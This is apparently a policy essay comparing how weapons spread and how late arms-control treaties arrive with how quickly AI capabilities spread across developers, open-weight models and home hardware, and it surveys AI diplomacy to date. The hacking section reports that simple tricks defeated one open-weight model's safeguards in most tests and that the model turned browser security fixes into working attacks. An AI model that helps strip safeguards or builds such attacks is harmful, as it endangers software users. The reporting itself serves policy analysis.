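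The first ten holders of a weapon are also better compared with the early adopters of a technology than with an average across a hundred countries. Fink and colleagues estimate that a tenth of the 73 countries in their electricity sample, or about seven, had electricity within 19 years of its invention. The fifth nuclear state tested its bomb 19 years after the first, so nuclear weapons reached a handful of countries about as fast as electricity did. After that, nuclear weapons spread more slowly. Half the sample had electricity within 54 years, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons after 81.

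### Fissile material, chemical precursors and code

Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as very expensive but easy for an armed force to absorb. Most of the expense is for fissile material plants, which have little use outside bombs and reactors. His theory predicts that rich states will get the weapons first and poorer ones later, as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and the sequence from the United States to North Korea fits. A state can also spread the investment over many years, because even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, while half a fleet of carriers would be much less useful.

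Chemical precursors have civilian buyers all over the world. A German chemist looking for pesticides discovered the first nerve agent in 1936, and a British pesticide that proved too toxic for farms led to the even deadlier V-series agents in the 1950s. A country with a chemical industry therefore already has much of what it needs to make chemical weapons. Its army also needs little reorganisation to use gas, since it can fire it from guns it already owns. For both reasons, gas is likely to spread quickly, as it did in the First World War.

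Writing code is expensive, but copying it is almost free. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) expects hardware and computing costs to limit who can create military algorithms, but expects finished algorithms to spread more easily because they are software. Copying can be fast, as when two rivals of the United States used a hacking tool within ten weeks of its publication. Building a cyber force takes longer, and the tenth country to have one got it about 14 years after the United States formed its first cyber unit.

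Drones combine software with hardware that many firms now sell. CNAS (2024) counted roughly two drone transfers a year to Africa between 1995 and 2019, and nearly 13 a year from 2020 to September 2023, after China and Turkey entered the market. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, which covers 2025, reports that states are producing and exporting these systems at much higher rates than before. Resistance within organisations can slow leading militaries more than newcomers. Horowitz describes the American air force, which fighter pilots dominate, as relatively hesitant to invest in drones.

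A count of holders also doesn't show how widely each military has adopted the weapon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that a military's ability to field an advanced system first can differ greatly from its ability to adopt that system throughout its units. A state may therefore appear in the table years before the weapon changes how it fights. The early count overstates the danger, but the state already has something to hide from treaty inspectors.

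### Why do treaties come so late?

People who study the record tend to give one of three explanations. States may be unable to regulate a weapon until they understand it, may ban only weapons they no longer need, or may act only after a horror.

Ignorance about weapons seems to explain why some early rules were badly drafted better than it explains why most rules came late. Scharre and Lamberth describe how states in the early twentieth century agreed to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, then found in wartime that submarines and aircraft could not operate effectively within the limits. The 1899 gas declaration covered shells but not cylinders. The test ban and the chemical convention did rest on decades of technical work, and states still cannot agree on what counts as a cyber weapon. But states banned blinding lasers without any experience of them in battle, and they understood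 cluster munitions for about 60 years before banning them. Knowledge of how to make fissile material dates from the 1940s, and there is still no treaty to stop its production.

**Lack of need** explains more cases. Leitenberg recounts that American officials gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because they were redundant beside nuclear weapons, and because very few other states had them and further spread would have hurt the United States. The nuclear powers accepted the partial test ban when they could still test underground, and France and China accepted the complete ban once they had finished their tests. Most members of the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear prohibition treaties either had no such weapons or did not expect to need them. Counting the ban on blinding lasers, this explanation fits seven of the nine weapons treaties since 1945. It also fits the failures, since states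 use hacking every day and Pakistan still wants more fissile material.

The two exceptions to the pattern of states giving up weapons they no longer needed are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States was still making new sarin shells in 1990, two years before negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty asked non-nuclear states to give up an option that several of them valued, while the five recognised powers kept their bombs. A state's signature also doesn't show that it no longer needed the weapon. The Soviet leadership decided on a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme in 1972, the year it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A fairer test would be what the state was buying and building in the years before it signed.

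Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness when explaining whether states ban it, and they regard value as more important. They call it oversimplified to say that states never ban a weapon with military value. Two earlier studies they review, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, also suggest that effectiveness matters most.

On a generous count, a horror preceded four of the nine treaties. Gas in the First World War led to the 1925 protocol, radioactive fallout to the partial test ban, and Israel's bombing of Lebanon to the cluster munitions convention. The harm from landmines built up over decades, and Iraq's gas attacks helped to restart the chemical weapons talks. But blinding lasers had no victims in war, and fear that more states would get nuclear weapons drove the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American decision on biological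 weapons followed an outcry over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The talks that followed Hiroshima, the worst of these horrors, failed.

The best predictor of whether the main military powers will accept a rule on a weapon is whether they can do without it, while a disaster is a better predictor of when talks will start. Forecasters who expect a disaster to lead to a treaty should also ask whether those powers would still need the weapon afterward.

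### Is a late treaty useless?

Whether a treaty comes in time depends on its aim. A treaty meant to stop anyone from getting a weapon has failed if someone already has it. Only the protocol on blinding lasers came early enough to meet that aim, and armies may not have wanted many of the lasers anyway.

A treaty can still limit how many countries hold a weapon. Since states adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, four more countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, has given them up. That is far fewer than Kennedy and others feared, although alliances and cost explain part of the difference. The treaty came early enough to achieve much of its limited aim.

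A treaty can also reverse the spread of a weapon, and the chemical convention has the best record of doing so. When it took effect, more than 80 years after Ypres, up to 20 states had chemical weapons. By December 2009, inspectors had verified the destruction of about 56% of the 71,194 tonnes declared by then, and the rest of the declared stocks were gone by 2023. Albania finished destroying its stocks in July 2007, South Korea in October 2008 and India in March 2009. These three countries are better evidence of the treaty's effect than the United States and Russia, which had already agreed with each other in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks.

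In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 12 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, which Tucker attributes partly to the political risk of accusing another state without proof. The convention's lists of chemicals subject to routine inspection also lagged behind the newer nerve agents. Even so, about a dozen fewer states had chemical weapons in 2010 than in the 1980s.

The biological convention looks much worse. American officials put the number of offensive programmes at four in 1972, ten in 1988, 12 in 1997 and 13 in 2001. If they were right, the number more than tripled after the ban. Leitenberg thinks the increase never happened and that the number probably stayed flat from the mid-1970s, then fell. The official count had fallen to six by 2006 or 2007, and in 2011 the State Department did not firmly attribute a programme to any state. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation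 still listed seven suspects in 2012. The convention has no inspectors, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Even where programmes are known to have ended, the biological treaty was not the only cause. Military defeat in 1991 stopped Iraq's programme, and American and British pressure in 1994 and 1995 helped stop South Africa's. The treaty may have given the United States and Britain better grounds for that pressure, but they might have applied it anyway.

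How much a late treaty can undo depends on what has to be destroyed. Inspectors can watch workers burn nerve agent and count the empty shells. A state that wanted the weapon back would still know how to make it, but would need new plants, chemicals and time. Poland and Finland show that a government can also buy a weapon again after destroying its entire stock. With software, nobody can verify that the last copy is gone, so a late rule could at best limit who uses it or restrict the hardware it runs on. Of the three aims, reversal looks the most achievable from the chemical precedent, but it is the hardest to apply to software.

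### Reading cause from the table

The weapons in the table with the fewest holders when their treaties were adopted are mostly those that remain rare today. Early treaties may have kept them rare, but their rarity may instead have made the treaties easier to agree, since a weapon that few states can build needs fewer signatures and inspections. Scharre and Lamberth make this point about nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and add that widely held weapons are harder to control because more states must agree. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a standard reason from game theory. As the number of actors grows, each one suffers a smaller share of the total harm from its own refusal to cooperate.

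A third factor can also slow a weapon's spread and make a treaty easier. The need for fissile material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and made them easier to inspect. Doubts about the value of biological weapons kept most states from building them and made the ban easy to sign. The small number of states with either weapon therefore doesn't show that its treaty worked.

Slow spread also has a drawback for negotiators. Horowitz argues that the first state to adopt a technology keeps its advantage longer when others are slow to copy it. The weapons that would be easiest to control are therefore often those whose holders have most to lose from a ban. The atomic bomb in 1946, when only the United States had it, is an example.

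A better test is whether the rate of spread changed when the treaty came. Most of the fall in the number of landmine producers came too early for the treaty's legal obligations to have caused it. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly after 1964, but with only ten states in total, one earlier or later test would change the result. The number of states holding chemical weapons rose through the 1980s and fell after the convention, which is the clearest reversal in the record. But the Cold War ended in the same few years, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the convention.

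## How fast AI capabilities spread

Nuclear weapons took 19 years to reach a fifth state, and armed drones took about ten. An AI capability now tends to reach a second company within weeks or a few months of its first public demonstration, and within three to seven months it tends to reach a model that anyone can download. Several groups measure these lags, and their figures differ mainly because they count different things.

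### Who holds an AI capability

The best AI models keep improving, so a forecaster has to track a fixed level of capability, such as a gold-medal score on a particular exam or the ability to build a working attack on a browser. A company that never catches up with the leader will still reach each level the leader has reached, only later.

A level of AI capability spreads in four steps. One developer reaches it first, and then a rival developer does. Next, an open-weight model reaches it, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Finally, a model small enough to run on a home computer reaches it. People who use a model over the internet do not count as holding the capability, because the developer can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

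The first rival developer to match an AI capability is equivalent to a weapon's second holder. If that developer is in another country, limiting the capability requires an agreement between states.

An open-weight release in effect gives the fifth and tenth holders a capability on the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then permanently loses control of the model. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors. The largest models still need a data centre, so governments could regulate the companies that rent out chips, but no such company is involved once the capability runs on a home computer.

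### How to measure the lag

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to count the days between an open-weight model's release and the first day a closed model, one that customers can use only through its developer, scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

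Neither number measures how long a given capability level stays out of public reach. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat its score 148 days later. Unless another open-weight model reached that level sooner, it took more than twice as long to spread as the 64-day figure implies. Open-weight models improve in jumps, so the lag is longest for levels just above the previous open-weight release.

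The research group Epoch AI measures the average lag instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores from resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient towards open-weight models, and requiring them to have the higher central score raises the lag to six months. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average of three months.

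Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones are probably too low. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Leading companies also have better models than they sell. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, American laboratories often take months to release a model, and Chinese laboratories use that time to keep improving their own scores. If a company held a model back for three months, a published lag of four months would really be seven.

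### Current lags

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a similar gap in 2026. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, about level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December. News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. These percentages are of little use for measuring how fast capabilities spread, because a small difference in score can take months to close.

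Rival American companies are much closer to each other. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169 on Epoch AI's index and Google had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google was less than three months of progress behind.

The lag for consumer hardware is the least well measured. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year or less, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. That estimate is now 16 months old, and the largest open-weight models have since grown far beyond home use. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter,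 it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would take nearly 60 high-end gaming cards.

| What trails what | Lag in months | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability (Epoch AI) | 3 | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability (Raschka) | 3 | 3 December 2026 |
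| Open-weight behind closed, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 | Models released by June 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 | October 2026 |
| Chinese behind American (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |
| Home computers behind the best models (Epoch AI) | 12 or less | August 2025 |

### The falling price of a fixed level

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper, because more people can afford to use it at scale. AISI compared prices for two pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28, or 45 times less. The drop was much smaller for the other pair, from $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2 four months later.

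These price falls are too uneven to turn into a yearly rate. An advertised price includes the seller's profit margin, so part of each fall reflects competition rather than cheaper computing. The comparison also covers only tasks that the cheaper model could do reliably. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as an older, mid-range Claude model.

### Why capabilities spread

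Better algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on the group's capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133 and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. The computation needed therefore halved at least every eight months or so. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within the margin of error of it, with about a tenth of the training computation. However, Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative.

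Developers also publish their methods. AI systems first reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. That same month, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) described a way to reach that score by having a model check and correct its own proofs. By September 2026 the chip company NVIDIA had published a full training method in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Blakeman, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). A competitor who reads such a paper can skip most of the failed experiments.

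A developer can save more time by training on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small NVIDIA model on several million worked solutions from larger open-weight models, mostly DeepSeek's. Sellers of closed models usually forbid customers from training competing models this way, but a customer collecting answers for training can look much like any other heavy user.

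AI capabilities also spread when researchers change employers and take unpublished knowledge with them. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, does not enforce non-compete clauses. A model's weights are a set of files, so a thief who copied them would have the capability within hours. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A theft from a leading laboratory would make the measured lags irrelevant for that model, much as the leak of the National Security Agency's hacking tools did for cyber weapons.

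### What holds capabilities back

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Export controls explain only part of that difference, because American companies also spend more. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold shortfall equals about two years of growth. Chinese models are about seven months behind, which suggests that algorithms, distillation and published methods make up for much of the missing hardware. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, so the gap in training chips may be smaller than the gap in total chips.

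In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of the model Claude Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while the industry was still reacting (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). By early November anyone could download a model that scored higher than Claude Fable 5. This suggests that restricting a model's export can delay foreign users by months rather than years, because rivals can still train their own models. Controls on chips reach further because they limit both training and large-scale use.

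Staying at the frontier of AI is getting more expensive. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The rising cost limits how many companies can be first to reach a new level of capability, but not how many can reach it later.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how leading developers can keep their lead while their existing capabilities spread. When training becomes more efficient, an "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of capability. A "performance effect" also lets every developer get further on the same budget, and those with the most computing power get furthest. An algorithm that lets a small company match GPT-4 also lets OpenAI build something much better. A rule on the newest capabilities would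 at first need the cooperation of a handful of companies, but a year later it would need to cover far more actors to control those same capabilities.

### Olympiad mathematics, step by step

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) records that OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Google DeepMind announced one within days.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that solved five of the six problems, as many as the two American systems (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). On 1 December it released DeepSeek-V3.2. According to Yang and colleagues, a version of that model was the first open-weight model to win gold at the IMO and two programming contests. The third step therefore took between four and five months.

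Yang and colleagues' model scored 35 points out of 42 in March 2026, eight months after the first announcement. It has 30 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 15 gigabytes and fit on one high-end gaming card, though compression can make a model perform worse. The eight-month gap is within Epoch AI's limit of a year.

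Two things make this spread look faster than it was. The later models took an exam whose problems and solutions were already public, and their training data may have included some of them. DeepSeek's result also took a lot of computing. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Someone with the weights and one graphics card could not repeat that quickly.

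### Hacking, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI counts both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has measured.

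Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights after two weeks of safety testing with those partners. The release came less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, and Britain took about as long to respond to the German chlorine attack of 1915.

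How closely GLM-5.3 matched American models depends on the test. In Z.ai's own results, it beat newer American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed two of them at building attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived" and that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for limited releases, so it had reasons to stress the danger. On Epoch AI's independent hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, so by that measure no open-weight model had quite matched it by late October, six months later. Barry estimates the lag on the same index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months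 behind on cyber*.

A model slightly behind the best ones can still be dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release.

| Step | Olympiad mathematics | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | July 2025 | April 2026 |
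| Rival developer | July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Open-weight model | By 1 December 2025 (under 5 months) | Around the end of August 2026 (under 5 months), slightly weaker |
| Small enough for a home computer | March 2026 (8 months) | By about April 2027, if the one-year pattern holds |

Both examples are famous results that many laboratories wanted to match. A capability that few people are trying to reproduce could stay with one developer for longer.

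### Will the lags widen?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models succeed at half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated, based largely on software tasks, that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

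At that pace, a follower L months behind can handle tasks 2^(−L/3.6) times as long as the leader's. A follower four months behind can handle tasks 46% as long, or about 12 hours when the leader can do 27. At seven months behind, the limit is seven hours, and at a year it is less than three. METR had earlier measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. At that slower pace, a follower four months behind could handle tasks 67% as long as the leader's. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

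The lag in months could also grow if the leading laboratories use their best unreleased models to speed up their own research. Suppose leader and follower both advance one step a month, with the follower four months behind, and then the leader doubles its speed. A year later the leader has advanced 24 steps and the follower 12, which puts the follower where the leader was eight months earlier. The follower will need another 16 months to reach the leader's current position. Published lags cover only capabilities that others have already matched, so when the leader is speeding up they understate how long its newest capabilities will stay scarce.

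That calculation unrealistically assumes that followers gain nothing from the leader's progress. They can distil each new model once it is on sale and use open-weight models to speed up their own research. Interconnects adds that if self-improvement depends on data from users, Chinese laboratories could benefit most, because they release models sooner. Leaders could limit copying by releasing less. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which kept most potential copiers from using it.

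The data so far do not settle whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier or falling behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, above the earlier trend, so the frontier seems to be speeding up. But open-weight models have roughly kept pace. By Raschka's count, their lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but the newer estimate is based on models released before any open-weight developer had tried to match Mythos Preview.

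## AI diplomacy so far and forms of agreement faster than a treaty

Models that anyone can download now tend to gain a new AI capability within three to seven months of its first appearance. Governments have rarely negotiated a binding limit on anything that quickly. They have signed two multilateral treaties devoted to AI, and neither limits what a developer may train or release. The rest of AI diplomacy consists of declarations, dialogues and a channel for reporting incidents. Some of this diplomacy has moved quickly, as did several Cold War agreements that left out the slowest parts of a treaty.

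### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2019 the Council of Europe, which wrote the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That committee had no mandate to draft a treaty, so its work counts as part of the wait before formal talks, like that of the chemical weapons working group of 1980. A new committee with a drafting mandate first met in April 2022, and the Council's ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. The formal talks took 25 months, and the whole process took four years and eight months.

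The nine completed weapons treaties took a median of 2.4 years to negotiate, or about five years when failed and unfinished talks are included. The AI convention took about as long as the completed treaties, but its parties gave up much less. They must make sure that the AI systems their public authorities use respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the systems' risks and give people a way to complain. Each party can decide how to deal with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt their national security work, and leaves out most research on systems that are not yet in use. It therefore largely excludes frontier models in company laboratories and armies' targeting software.

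The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, and still had too few at the end of 2025. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime had the same threshold and took effect two years and seven months after it opened for signature. At that pace, the AI convention would take effect in April 2027. China did not take part in the talks, and the Council had expelled Russia a few weeks before they began.

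### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but not the United States. The process took just under a year, which is faster than all but one of the nine weapons treaties counting from the start of formal talks, and faster than all nine counting from the first proposal.

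The speed comes from the organisation's purpose, which China describes as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. That purpose does not require any member to give up a capability. Agreements of this kind usually require states to take part in a body and help pay for it, and leave harder questions to its later meetings.

Such a body can become more important over time. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, states approved its statute in October 1956, and the IAEA opened the following year. At first it largely promoted civil nuclear power, and inspection became its main job only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. But the United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the IAEA, while WAICO does not include the country with the most capable AI models.

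### Summit declarations

Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research into the risks. The declaration came five months after the announcement and created no legal duties.

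In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further and said they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, aiming to have proposals ready for the next summit. China did not sign. That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no agreed thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The first of these three declarations, which was also the least specific, is the only one that both the United States and China signed. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, also ended in a non-binding declaration.

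The most concrete promise came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But each company sets its own limits, and nobody else can enforce them.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Both cover only civilian uses, and neither can make rules.

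These declarations most resemble the voluntary norms on state hacking of 2015, and a government that ignores them likewise risks only its reputation.

### The United States and China

The United States and China held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

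Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel at their second summit of the year, in Washington in late September. Each government announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which reproduces both governments' wording. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese version called it AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

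Few details of the incident channel are public. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists as open questions which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information by 17 November on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

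On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be the first step towards verification, because two governments cannot check a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure them.

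The November exchange may not have taken place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue and no document from one. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails on AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

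The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in two ways, as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations. An autonomous drone that picks out a single vehicle would break the first version of the rule but might not break the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Until the governments publish a common text, a forecaster should treat Bessent's account as one side's description of a conversation.

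### What the two governments have ruled out

Trump has been fairly consistent in opposing strong rules. On the first day of the talks in Washington he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). He has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His tone had softened by 9 November (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026), but on the day of the Shenzhen summit he again said he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent added that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the summit.

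Xi did not share the position that Trump attributed to China. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. But Xinhua's reports of the two summits contain no offer to limit Chinese models or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Gromyko's 1946 proposal had a similar logic, since the side that is behind gives up very little by calling for restraint when the side that is ahead is certain to refuse.

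The table dates the AI measures by the same rules as the weapons treaties where they apply.

| Measure | First proposal | Agreement | Time | Legal force | What it commits states to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | September 2019 | Adopted May 2024 | 4 years 8 months | Binding on parties once in force | Protect human rights when using AI |
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023 | November 2023 | 5 months | None | Cooperate on research into risks |
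| WAICO | July 2025 | Signed July 2026 | Just under a year | Founding agreement | Set up an organisation |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | May 2026 (dialogue) | September 2026 | 4 months | None | Talk, and report serious incidents |
| Human control of military AI | 2024, for nuclear weapons | November 2026, by Bessent's account | 2 years | None | Keep humans involved in military decisions |

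### Two draft agreements from researchers

No government has published a draft treaty to limit frontier AI, so researchers have written their own. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's staff think that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. They use the word to mean AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, which is narrower than Trump's use of it.

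The draft regulates training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Several existing models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 times the limit, and GPT-4 about 21 times.

To enforce this, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips.

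An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and in practice a training run uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen chips would then do roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in about two years. The rule on chips would therefore make the upper threshold very slow to reach, but it would not stop a small group from crossing the lower one unseen.

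The draft also restricts research, which is its most contentious part. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Without a halt to research on better algorithms, a fixed limit on computation would permit more capable models every year, and eventually home computers would be enough to train them. Scher and colleagues think the restriction can be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. They would still have to monitor people's work, which the IAEA does not have to do when it weighs uranium.

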